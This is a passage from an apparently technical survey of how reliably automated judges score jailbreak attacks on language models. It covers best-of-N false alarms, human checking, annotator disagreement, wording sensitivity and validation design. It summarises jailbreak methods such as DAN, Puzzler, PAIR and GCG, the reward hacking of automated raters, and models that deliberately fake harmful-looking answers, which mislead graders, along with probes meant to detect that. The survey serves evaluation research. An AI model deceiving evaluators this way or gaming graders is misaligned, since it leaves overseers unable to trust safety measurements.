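We would need labels for several answers to each request to know which column is closest to the truth. Stroebl and colleagues' programming results are evidence against the first column, because the wrong solutions were concentrated on particular tasks.

Requiring several flags also changes what the ASR measures. An attacker needs only one harmful answer, so an attack that gets one in 10,000 tries has succeeded, but it would fail a test that requires five flags. Hughes and colleagues found that resending a successful BoN prompt produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so a real jailbreak may not repeat often. Rerunning the same prompt is an easy way to get more flags, but those flags are even less independent than flags from different prompts.

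### Papers that had people check the successes

A more direct remedy is to have people read the flagged answers. If a search stops at its first flag, they have at most one answer to read per request, however many the attack drew. Hughes and colleagues used 159 HarmBench requests, so with 10,000 draws per request, the judge could have to score 1.59 million answers for each target model, but a person would read no more than 159.

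They reviewed every flagged output for this reason, citing earlier warnings about imperfect classifiers and repeated sampling. After the review, BoN's success rate was 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% on GPT-4o. Sending Claude the unaltered request once succeeded 0.6% of the time. So BoN can be very effective even with false alarms removed, which is another reason not to rely on its last place in the audit. The two studies used different target models and judges, but both took their requests from HarmBench and counted partial compliance as harmful.

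The human check doesn't recover successes lost when a false alarm ended a search early. Hughes and colleagues marked those requests as failures and did not resume the search, and they say this is why the success rates on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off at large numbers of draws. They reduced the problem by having the search skip flagged answers that were very short or nearly identical to the request, or that contained phrases typical of a model trying to decode a message. Their final figures are probably still too low, since some of the abandoned searches would have succeeded.

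*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applies the same safeguard, manual checking, to attacks that learn from feedback. It tests 12 published defences with reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, gradient methods and human testers, and reports success rates above 90% against most of them. The paper notes that automated raters are open to reward hacking, in which an optimiser raises the score without achieving the goal, and its team manually verified every attack to make sure none exploited the scoring. This check was probably most useful for jailbreaks such as the one against Circuit Breakers, which reached 100% on HarmBench. Circuit Breakers trains a model to give incoherent output when a request is unsafe, and Schwinn and colleagues expect such text to make judging harder. Success against one of the defences for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data a model reads) meant printing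 a fixed phrase, which needs no judgement about harm.

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) uses GPT-4o with the same settings to steer the attack and to score the final results, for its own method and for every baseline, "so that no method is advantaged by a different evaluator". But a shared judge is only fair if every method searches against it to the same extent. The paper also stores each verdict and reuses it, so if GPT-4o wrongly rates an answer as harmful during the search, the same mistake counts as a success at the end. A manual spot check found the scores consistent with human judgement, but the paper gives no numbers.

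Such a design can hide errors. Stroebl and colleagues found the wrong solutions in their study only because they checked them with different tests from the ones used to select them. A second judge for the final score would help in the same way, as long as it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. HarmBench's smaller classifier exists for this purpose, though it shares many errors with the main one.

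For *RedDarwin* (2026), two people scored 100 answers, sampled whether or not the judge had flagged them. One agreed with the judge on 95 and the other on 96. That is good agreement, and it may be enough for an attack that draws a few answers per request, but it is almost no evidence of how reliable the judge is when an attack draws thousands. Even if all 100 answers had been harmless and the judge had flagged none of them, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, or 30 times the rate in the first table above. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless answers with no false alarms.

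## Target models that give false harmful answers

Having people read the flagged answers helps only if they can tell a real jailbreak from a false alarm. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) reports that some recent models, instead of refusing a harmful request, write instructions that look dangerous but contain deliberate errors, which could fool most readers. For example, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B gave a detailed chemical procedure involving two substances that don't exist.

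The sets used to validate the standard judges probably contain few such answers. Most of their target models date from 2023, and none of the labelling schemes distinguishes deliberate falsehoods from honest mistakes.

### How often models chose to fake

In the main experiment, Panfilov and colleagues gave each model requests from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests. For each request, they offered the model three options: pretend to comply, refuse, or really comply. Each option came with an argument in its favour and a worked example. The model had to reason about the options, pick one and write the matching answer. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often models fake answers unprompted.

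Many models pretended to comply more often than they refused, but it is hard to explain why models differ in this. In the Gemini family, newer and larger models pretended more often. Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 tended to pretend, but Grok 3 did not, and GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. Across 41 models, the correlation between pretending and general capability was weak and not significant (r = 0.21, p = 0.18).

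The paper gives exact rates for Alibaba's Qwen3 models:

| Model | Faked, reasoning on | Faked, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.4% | 5.1% |

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that reasoning has no significant effect, but comparing four models with reasoning to four without could easily miss an effect. Their text also swaps the two averages, which are 5.5% with reasoning and 3.6% without.

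These rates are probably too high for ordinary use, since a model that would never fake an answer unprompted may still choose to when faking is on a list of options. The evidence for unprompted faking is anecdotal. Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and saw answers that appeared to comply but were safe, which misled automated graders. Such answers needn't contain anything false. They also cite a report that Claude 3 Opus sometimes pretended to accept a request and then gave unhelpful information.

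### Scores from eight judges

A second experiment tested how convincing the fakes could be. Panfilov and colleagues directly asked more than 80 models for fake answers to the ClearHarm requests, filtered out the refusals, and ran eight judges on the rest. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for five of the models. An ideal judge of usable harm would score every fake near 0.

| Judge | Nemotron Nano 4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 |
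|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench prompt (GPT-5 mini) | 0.44 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| StrongREJECT (GPT-5 mini) | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| WildGuard | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| JailJudge | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| HarmScore | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
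| Llama Guard (first version) | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

More capable models generally wrote fake harmful answers that scored higher. The failures of StrongREJECT and HarmScore are the most surprising, because both are meant to measure how useful an answer is as well as whether the model complied. Even with GPT-5 mini as the grader, StrongREJECT gave 30 of the 65 models in the full table an average score above 0.9. Llama Guard gave the lowest scores, but Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to miss harmful answers in general.

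The trend has exceptions. GPT-5 averaged only 0.15 across the judges, but its StrongREJECT score varied so much between runs (0.37 ± 0.40) that few of its answers can have passed the refusal filter. For Grok 4, the JailbreakBench and HarmBench judges both give 0.76, while StrongREJECT gives 0.98. For Grok 2, three judges give exactly 0.504. These matching scores suggest that some answers never reached those judges and were counted as zeros, which would make the Grok averages too low.

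Vicuna 7B, a weak model from 2023, averaged 0.85, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. It may have ignored the instruction and complied with the harmful requests, in which case the judges were right to give it high scores. Panfilov and colleagues didn't check the ClearHarm answers for accuracy. They also had no matching set of accurate harmful answers, so the table doesn't show whether judges score false answers any lower than accurate ones.

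Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tried newer judges on 154 answers from the same project. In each case, the target model had chosen to fake. All the judges in this table ran on Gemini 3 Flash:

| Judge | Fakes counted as jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% |
| JADES | 79.2% |
| Plain chat-model judge | 57.8% |
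| Plain judge with web search | 57.1% |
| SEAV (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 42.2% |

SEAV splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources, checks that the steps are in a sensible order, and then scores the whole answer. Adding web search alone barely helped the plain judge, changing its total by one answer. Changing the model behind the judge had a larger effect. With GLM-5 in place of Gemini, SEAV counted only 18.2% of the fakes as jailbreaks, although Wu and colleagues describe their results as stable across judge models.

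The study didn't independently check that the 154 answers were false, so some of the remaining 18% to 42% may be accurate. It reused the old answers, so it doesn't cover newer target models, and no replication on models from 2026 seems to exist.

Another of their tests avoids the doubt about accuracy. They took 137 harmless how-to guides and put the steps in an order that couldn't work, such as using a part before making it. StrongREJECT had counted 136 of the original guides as successful answers, and reordering the steps changed only 1.5% of those verdicts. SEAV changed its verdict on 61%. A language model worked out which steps depended on which, so some of the "broken" guides may still work, but StrongREJECT's verdicts clearly depend little on whether a procedure would succeed.

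### Checking that the answers were false

Few people can check whether a weapon recipe works, and nobody should test one, so Panfilov and colleagues used maths problems instead, an idea from *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025). EvilMath is a set of school problems with harmful themes such as smuggling, and UnicornMath has the same sums with harmless themes. Panfilov and colleagues kept the problems that a model solved in the harmless version, then gave it the harmful version and told it to answer harmful questions dishonestly. They counted any wrong answer as deliberate.

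They used these answers to test a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). The probe was trained on 306 true statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be dishonest. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Deliberately wrong answers | Caught by the probe | Correct answers | Wrongly flagged |
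|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 3 | 165 | 54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18 | 13 | 153 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27 | 25 | 143 | 15 |
| Nemotron-32B | 52 | 41 | 106 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85 | 84 | 85 | 7 |

The probe worked well on QwQ-32B and fairly well on the other two large models. It failed on the smallest, but four errors in 169 problems could be ordinary slips, in which case there was no dishonesty to detect. The results are also somewhat flattering, because Panfilov and colleagues used the same problems to choose which layer of the network the probe should read. (The column they label "FPR", for false positive rate, is really the share of flags that were wrong. For Qwen3-32B it says 37.5%, which is 15 of 40 flags, when the false positive rate is 15 of 143, or 10.5%.)

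When instructed to be dishonest, QwQ-32B gave wrong answers to only half of the problems and Qwen3-32B to 16%. Models may have followed the instruction more often on ClearHarm, where the requests are plainly dangerous. The probe flagged at least 99.6% of the three 32B models' fake answers to ClearHarm requests and less than 5% of their answers to ordinary harmless requests.

That comparison leaves open whether the probe reacts to lying, to dangerous subjects or to the instruction itself. Two further tests help:

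- Panfilov and colleagues ran the GCG suffix attack on Qwen3-32B with 50 ClearHarm requests. When the model had an instruction to fake, the HarmBench classifier soon counted the attack as successful, but the probe marked 96% of the outputs as deceptive. With an ordinary safety prompt, the probe marked the answers that complied as honest, so dangerous content alone doesn't set it off.
- They trained a version of QwQ-32B to answer harmful maths problems wrongly without any instruction. The probe still separated its wrong answers from its correct ones, with an F1 of 96%.

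The same training on Qwen3-32B exposed a weakness in the probe. The model often planned in its reasoning to mislead the user but then gave the correct answer, and the probe flagged those answers too. The probe seems to detect an intention to deceive, which usually but not always leads to a false answer.

On average, GPT-5 did as well as the probe by reading the models' written reasoning, which often includes an explicit plan to mislead. Outside evaluators may not be able to use either method, because a probe needs the model's activations and many companies hide their models' full reasoning.

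### When the judge and the reader are both wrong

Having people label enough of the new answers reveals the failures described in earlier sections. It may not reveal this one, because people may mistake false answers for harmful ones just as the judge does. Suppose a target model gives 100 refusals, 60 accurate harmful answers and 40 convincing but false ones. The judge and a reader without expertise both call the last two groups harmful, so they agree on those 100 answers even though both are wrong about 40 of them.

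A judge and a non-expert annotator could agree on every answer, giving a kappa of 1, and both report an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, while a chemist or a security engineer would find only 30% of the answers usable. Against the expert's labels, the judge's accuracy would be 80% and its kappa 0.6.

If a new version of the model replaces 80 of its refusals with fake harmful answers, the reported ASR rises to 90% and the judge still agrees perfectly with the human labels, but the number of usable harmful answers hasn't changed. Correcting the ASR with the judge's sensitivity and specificity wouldn't help, because both would be estimated from the same mistaken labels.

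Panfilov and colleagues say that people without expertise can't verify false harmful answers, but they didn't test any such people. The claim seems likely to hold for chemistry and less likely to hold for a simple scam. Souly and colleagues asked labellers to take points off for factual errors, but labellers can only do that for errors they notice.

The results of Wu and colleagues show that ordinary validation reveals little about this problem. On 262 human-labelled answers from an existing collection, StrongREJECT with Gemini 3 Flash matched the human label 92% of the time and caught every answer that people had called a jailbreak. Most researchers would accept a judge with those figures, but it also counted 95.5% of the fakes as jailbreaks.

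### Complying and giving usable help

A judge that flags a convincing but false harmful answer may be right or wrong, depending on what its label is meant to measure. Under rules that count only compliance, such as those of HarmBench and *A Coin Flip for Safety*, flagging the answer is correct. Under StrongREJECT, which scores how useful an answer is to an attacker, it is an error.

The HarmBench rule has a problem of its own here. Mazeika and colleagues wanted it to test safety training, and a deliberate fake means that the training worked. The four cases look like this:

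| The target model's answer | Appears to comply | Usable by an attacker | Safety training held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | no | no | yes |
| Sincere attempt with mistakes | yes | no | no |
| Deliberate fake | yes | no | yes |
| Accurate harmful answer | yes | yes | no |

A model's sincere but mistaken answer can be word for word the same as a deliberately false one. No judge that reads only the answer can tell them apart, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SEAV can't. A fact-checking judge would be enough to measure how much dangerous knowledge leaks out, but determining whether an attack broke the model's safety training would also require the model's reasoning or activations.

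Harmful answers can also be false by mistake, because jailbreaks often make models less accurate. Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as maths, then jailbroke them and checked whether the answers were correct. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) had already argued that a jailbroken answer may be invented or unworkable, and that evaluators should consider the potential for real harm as well as policy violations.

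Finer labels avoid some of the confusion. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, sort answers into rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. Using labels from five graduate students, they found that a widely used GPT-4 judge overstated the ASR by 27% on average. That figure covers every kind of failed answer, so it doesn't show how many were false. The students may also have missed subtle errors and labelled some false answers successful.

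Checking accuracy can also understate the risk. Wu and colleagues point out that a model should refuse some requests outright, such as those for sexual images of children, chemical weapons or threats against a named person. Any non-refusal to these requests is a failure, even if the content is wrong. Accuracy also matters little for propaganda, which can be effective even when it is false.

The difference between appearing to comply and giving usable help will matter more if developers start using false answers as a defence. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses several cooperating agents to mislead attackers over a long conversation, and reports how often attackers are misled alongside the usual measures. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) gives decoy answers to suspicious users and scores each decoy separately on how valuable it looks to an attacker and whether it contains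 dangerous information that someone could act on. A judge that measures only compliance would count every convincing decoy as a jailbreak, so a more effective defence would make the system look less safe.

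## Where human annotators disagree, and on what counts as harm

The judge and the human reader can make the same mistake on false harmful answers. Human readers disagree with each other on many other answers, so no judge can match all of them.

### Agreement between annotators, by attack

Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, had three people label 850 answers under the safety policy of MLCommons, the industry group behind the benchmark that Maple and colleagues describe. The answers came from eight attacks and a control set of ordinary instructions. Besides PAIR, the attacks include:

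- DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which asks the model to play a character without rules;
- Puzzler, which gives clues to the harmful request instead of stating it;
- an adaptive attack, which tunes the prompt using the probabilities that the target model assigns to its next words.

The researchers measured agreement among the annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to three or more people. The formula is the same, but p_o is the share of pairs of annotators who agree, averaged over all the answers. The chance term p_e depends on how often the annotators as a group use each label. With three annotators and two labels, all three pairs agree when the vote is unanimous, and one of the three agrees when the vote splits two to one.

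The second and third columns below are published figures. The others are calculated from the paper's results, assuming three labels for every answer.

| Attack | All three agree | Fleiss' kappa | Harmful by majority | Harmful to at least one annotator | Harmful to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack (50 answers) | 100% | 1.00 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| PAIR (100) | 93% | 0.89 | 33 | 35 | 28 |
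| DAN (100) | 92% | 0.53 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Puzzler (100) | 64% | 0.48 | 74 | 78 | 42 |

The annotators were unanimous about equally often on PAIR and DAN, but the kappas are far apart. For DAN, the observed agreement p_o is 0.92 + 0.08 × 1/3, or 0.947. A kappa of 0.53 implies a chance agreement p_e of about 0.887, which corresponds to 94% of the labels being the same (0.94² + 0.06²). Llama 2 7B resisted nearly all the DAN prompts, so almost every label was "harmless", which lowers kappa even when raw agreement is high.

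The low kappa still reflects real disagreement. The three annotators agreed on only three of the 11 DAN answers that at least one of them called harmful. Their high unanimity comes from answers that nobody found harmful, which were probably mostly refusals. Eleven answers is a tiny sample, but these answers determine the attack success rate.

The annotators disagreed much more on Puzzler. They split on 36 of the 100 answers, and on 32 of those, two annotators said "harmful" and one said "harmless". Puzzler never states the harmful request outright, so an answer may help with it without mentioning it, and readers may differ on whether that counts as harmful.

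The kappa of 1.00 for the adaptive attack means only that the annotators all agreed. They labelled every answer "harmful", so p_e is also 1 and the formula gives 0/0. The same happens with the control set, where they labelled every answer "harmless". Without these two sets, the average kappa falls from the published 0.79 to 0.72. The adaptive attack's answers also came from a different target model, Llama 2 70B, while those in the other three rows came from Llama 2 7B.

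### A judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other

*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini as the judge and checked it against two annotators. The judge agreed with each annotator more often than the annotators agreed with each other, but this alone doesn't show that the judge is better than a person.

Suppose the judge agrees with each of two annotators on 82% of the answers, and the annotators agree with each other on 76%. With only two labels, the judge always matches exactly one annotator on the 24% of answers where they differ. If it matches each equally often, those answers add 12 points to its agreement with each, as random guessing would. The other 70 points come from the answers on which the annotators agree. The judge therefore contradicts both annotators on 6% of all answers, or about one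 in 13 of those on which they agree.

This would make the judge about as good a substitute for one annotator as the other annotator is. That is useful, but it is a low bar when the annotators often disagree. If e is the judge's error rate on the answers where both people agree, it passes the test whenever

0.76 × (1 − e) + 0.12 > 0.76

which allows e to be almost 16%. If the annotators agreed with each other 95% of the time, e would have to be below 2.6%. So careless annotators make the test easier to pass.

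### Three rules for harm

Annotators who agree with each other perfectly can still disagree with another dataset's annotators, because the two groups follow different rules. SORRY-Bench counts as harm any substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it follows a warning. HarmBench counts any unambiguous and non-minimal instance of the requested behaviour, even if it wouldn't work.

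The version of the MLCommons policy that Suleymanov and colleagues gave to one of their judges has more exceptions. It allows general information that anyone could find with a search engine, but not uncommon knowledge or a worked-out plan. It allows crimes in a story if they serve the narrative and don't encourage real harm. Health, legal or financial advice breaks the policy if it lacks a clear disclaimer. Ambiguous cases are treated as allowed, except for child sexual exploitation.

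A literal reading of the three rules gives these labels:

| Answer | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete house lease, with a clear legal disclaimer | harmful | harmful | harmless |
| A medical treatment plan with no disclaimer | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| An enthusiastic promise to write fake news, with no article | harmless | harmless | harmful |

The last row is based on a real answer that JAILJUDGE's annotators labelled safe. Suleymanov and colleagues list this as label noise because the policy also forbids encouraging or endorsing a crime, but the annotators may have required the answer to contain something harmful.

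A judge can appear to fail when only the rule for what counts as harm has changed. Suppose that, of 100 answers, 30 give detailed help with crimes, 20 give legal or medical advice with a disclaimer, and 50 are refusals, and that a judge flags only the first 30. Under the MLCommons policy, those 30 are the only harmful answers, so the judge makes no mistakes and its kappa is 1. Under SORRY-Bench's rule, the 20 advice answers are harmful too, so the judge's sensitivity is 60%, its accuracy 80% and its kappa 0.6. A similar difference in rules probably explains part of the HarmBench classifier's low sensitivity on SORRY-Bench.

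*CourtGuard* presents a debate judge like that of Lin and colleagues, except that its debaters cite passages from a written policy. In one experiment, Suleymanov and colleagues changed only that policy. Adding OpenAI's usage policies to the MLCommons document raised the judge's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.7% on 300 JAILJUDGE answers and from 80.0% to 85.2% on 210 HarmBench answers. These are gains of 14 and 11 answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

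gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies whatever written policy it receives, shows a larger gap. With the MLCommons policy, it matched 92% of the labels people assigned under that policy. On a sample from BeaverTails, an older safety dataset with its own labels, it matched 57%. The two datasets also contain different answers, so the gap can't be attributed to the labeling rules alone.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

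Even when the definition of harm stays the same, its wording can matter. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 sets of instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 12 define harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. They tell the judge either to check each claim separately or to assess the answer as a whole, with or without giving it the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations has three wordings.

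The judge then graded six models' answers to HarmBench's 400 text requests. It rated 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful under one set of instructions and 37.5% under another. The two sets differ in structure, role and wording, but changing only the wording raised the rate from 13.3% to 33.3%. The third wording gave DeepSeek's highest rate in all four combinations of structure and role.

Most of this sensitivity comes from copyright requests. Averaged over the target models, the harmful rate on these requests varied by 39.6 points between instructions, compared with 5.4 points or less on every other subject. Copyright makes up 100 of the 400 requests, so it contributes 9.9 points to the overall variation, while the other six subjects together contribute at most 2.7. A researcher who tests attacks on requests about weapons or malware should expect much smaller effects from rewording the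 instructions.

DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 sets of instructions, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied with the instructions. Zhang had no human labels to test whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found much less sensitivity to wording. They reworded their judging template three times without changing the definitions, and the accuracy of most of their 13 judges barely changed. Their five categories of harm (misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate) don't include copyright, which fits the pattern in Zhang's results. They also measured accuracy, which can stay level while the share of responses judged harmful rises, if false alarms replace misses.

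### Judges that keep their own rule

Alloula and colleagues found that giving a judge a new definition of harm often changes its verdicts no more than such rewording does. They gave the judges altered definitions, one of which counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. On their multilingual dataset, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions, but they changed about 5%. The judges were about as accurate with the ordinary definition as with none, so their agreement with people doesn't show that they applied the written rule.

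The judges could follow a rule unrelated to harm. When told that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, most of them labelled every answer correctly, although the Claude models mislabelled 15% to 35% of answers containing material that would normally be unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "A" and "B" and kept the altered definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts than they had with the original labels. So the judges mostly understood the definitions but relied instead on what they had learned about safety in training.

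Most of these tests used people's requests rather than models' answers, though Alloula and colleagues report consistent results for answers. Copying a new dataset's definition of harm into the judge's prompt may therefore not be enough to make the judge apply it.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found judges more responsive to policy changes. They tested four small chat models as judges on records of AI agents' actions, not on jailbreak answers. Switching from a strict to a lenient version of the policy changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe". Weng and colleagues deliberately filled half of their main sample with cases that people label differently under strict and lenient standards, so if the cases used for this test kept that balance, a perfect judge would change about half of its verdicts.

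Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators confirmed that each rewrite was equivalent. These rewrites changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did. The researchers conclude that judges react about as strongly to changes in wording as to changes in meaning, but their figures don't support this.

The two studies are compatible if instructions can easily make a judge stricter or more lenient about content it already rates as harmful, but can't easily reverse which content it rates as harmful. That would explain why the instruction "only clear and significant violations" works and "sexual content is always unsafe, self-harm never is" mostly doesn't. Neither study tests this directly.

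### Comparing the judge's drop with the annotators' drop

Suleymanov and colleagues also ran existing judges on their human-labelled answers, so a judge's fall in agreement can be compared with the annotators' own. Between PAIR and Puzzler, the share of annotator pairs who agreed fell 19 points, from 95% to 76%. The agreement of JAILJUDGE's trained judge with the human labels fell 32 points, from 92% to 60%, which looks like a clear loss of judging ability.

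The two falls are measured differently, however. The judge's figure is its agreement with the majority label, while the annotators' figure is their agreement with each other. If the judge were compared with each annotator separately, its fall could be from 18 to 46 points, depending on how many of its errors were on answers that had split the annotators. All 31 harmful Puzzler answers it missed could be among the 32 that one annotator also called harmless. At the low end of the range, the judge would have done no worse on the new attack than the annotators.

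A second judge shows the opposite pattern. Llama 3 70B, told to reason before scoring, matched the majority label on 92% of Puzzler answers but only 61% of PAIR answers. The annotators split on just seven PAIR answers, so at least 32 of this judge's 39 errors were on answers that all three had labelled the same way, and human disagreement can't explain those. A fault in the set-up might explain them, because JAILJUDGE's multi-agent method scored 90% on PAIR with the same Llama model.

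Researchers should therefore have at least two people label the new answers independently, using the definition of harm from the original validation, and compare the judge with each of them. A drop in the judge's agreement with the annotators is evidence of worse judging only to the extent that it exceeds the drop in the annotators' agreement with each other on the same answers.

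## How to test transfer and correct for its failure

Most studies so far can show that a judge did worse on new answers, but not whether the cause was the attack, the mix of answers or the definition of harm. A validation study designed to separate these causes could do so with existing statistical methods.

### A validation that could show transfer

Call each pairing of an attack family with a target model a cell. The test then has five steps.

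1. Collect answers from several attack families and several target models, and include plain requests as a baseline.
2. Draw a random sample of answers from every cell, including answers that the judge passed. Have two people label them independently, using the definition of harm that the judge received.
3. Leave out one attack family. Use the remaining families for every decision about the judge, including its training data, its grading instructions, its cut-off and the choice between rival judges. Then freeze the judge and run it on the missing family.
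4. Repeat this until every family has had its turn, and then do the same for target models.
5. Report sensitivity and specificity for every cell, with the counts behind them.

Step 2 prevents verification bias, a problem that limits what *A Coin Flip for Safety* can show. Step 3 matters less for an off-the-shelf chat model with a fixed prompt, because nobody has fitted anything to the answers.

A judge's score on the attack family left out of its development also needs a baseline. For example, a judge developed without multi-turn attacks might classify 80% of multi-turn answers correctly, against 90% of other answers. Multi-turn answers may be unfamiliar to this judge, or they may be hard for any judge. A second judge, developed the same way but with multi-turn answers included, can help separate these explanations. Both judges are then tested on new multi-turn answers. If both score 80%,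 the answers are hard. If the second scores 90%, the first lost ten points because it was unfamiliar with multi-turn answers.

HAJailBench already has enough human labels for a version of this test, with about 925 answers per attack setting. Researchers also hold out attacks when they test a defence. *ShallowDefend*, for example, trains its defence on five families of multi-turn attack and tests it on three benchmarks not used in training.

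### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of two-way comparison in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, but their judges pick the better of two answers to a question instead of assessing harm. Both answers come from the same model, and one is correct and the other wrong. The questions come from two datasets, one of competition maths problems and one of multiple-choice questions on 14 subjects.

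Singh and colleagues trained some judges on answers from four weaker models, such as Gemma 2 9B, and others on answers from five stronger models, such as Llama 3.3 70B. They tested each judge on both kinds of answer. They ran every comparison with three base models and three training methods, which gave nine versions of each. The table shows the results for the maths problems, in percentage points of accuracy.

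| Comparison | Change across the nine versions |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on weaker models: moving from weaker to stronger models' answers | −0.9 to −6.2 |
| Judge trained on stronger models: moving from stronger to weaker models' answers | +1.9 to −3.4 |
| Stronger models' answers: training on stronger instead of weaker models | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Weaker models' answers: training on stronger instead of weaker models | +2.1 to −3.3 |

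All nine judges trained on weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers. Eight of the nine judges trained on stronger models' answers did better on those than on the weaker models' answers, so the stronger models' answers weren't simply harder to judge. The mismatch between training and test answers seems to have caused much of the loss.

Further training an existing judge sometimes made retraining from scratch unnecessary. For one training method, Singh and colleagues further trained judges from weaker models on stronger models' answers. This reduced the advantage of judges trained only on stronger models from 4.3–7.0 points to 0–3.3 points.

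New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new models did. On the maths problems, accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. This is a reason to be cautious about the trained judges in SORRY-Bench, whose training data included labelled answers to every request in the test set.

These numbers don't apply to jailbreaks, because in maths grading an answer is right or wrong, nobody is trying to fool the judge, and there are no refusals. The study is also a better comparison of weaker and stronger models than of older and newer ones, since Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the "strong" models, came out a month before Ministral 8B, one of the "weak" ones. But a trained judge can lose accuracy when the answering models improve, even without an attack. The HarmBench classifier was trained on answers from models released in 2023 or earlier, so its published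 error rates need rechecking on current models.

### How many answers to label

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on familiar answers, and we want to notice if its accuracy on a new cell is only 80%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of labels needed in each of the two samples:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of noticing a real fall at 80%. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 199, so 200 is a good round number. The requirement changes quickly with the size of the fall:

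| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labels needed per cell |
|---|---|
| 85% | about 685 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 70% | about 60 |

Accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and harmless answers. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore more informative, but estimating them takes more labels. If 10% of the answers in a cell are harmful, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 harmful ones. A judge that catches 18 of these has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but its true sensitivity could be from about 70% to 97%. Labelling more of the answers that the judge flagged helps, provided the analysis corrects for the uneven sampling, as explained below.

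Labeling several answers to the same request also gives less information per label, because those answers tend to succeed or fail together and the judge's verdicts on them tend to agree. If 200 labels cover five answers to each of 40 requests, and the judge's errors on answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.2, the sample is equivalent to only 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 111, independent labels. Labeling one answer to each of 200 requests would be better.

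Hand-labeling 200 answers for every pair of attack and target model is impractical for a large benchmark. PandaBench, built by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), covers 19 attacks and 49 target models, which makes 931 possible pairs and 186,200 labels. The SORRY-Bench annotators labeled about 580 altered answers in five hours. At that speed, one person would need about 1,600 hours.

A single paper presenting one new attack on five target models would need 1,000 labels, or about nine hours of reading for each annotator at the same speed. Long conversations would take more time, but labeling would still be a small part of the work behind most attack papers.

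### What recent papers checked

Three recent papers validated their own judges, and none of them reports error rates for each attack and target model.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Said and Sani | Irpan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled for harm | 279 | 270 | 80 |
| How the answers were chosen | at random, from eight pairings of attacker and target model | stratified random sample of 1,440 | only prompts on which the judge rated two models differently |
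| Average labels per cell | about 35 per pairing | about 11 per condition | not applicable |
| Judge's agreement with the human labels | 88% | 87% | 91% |

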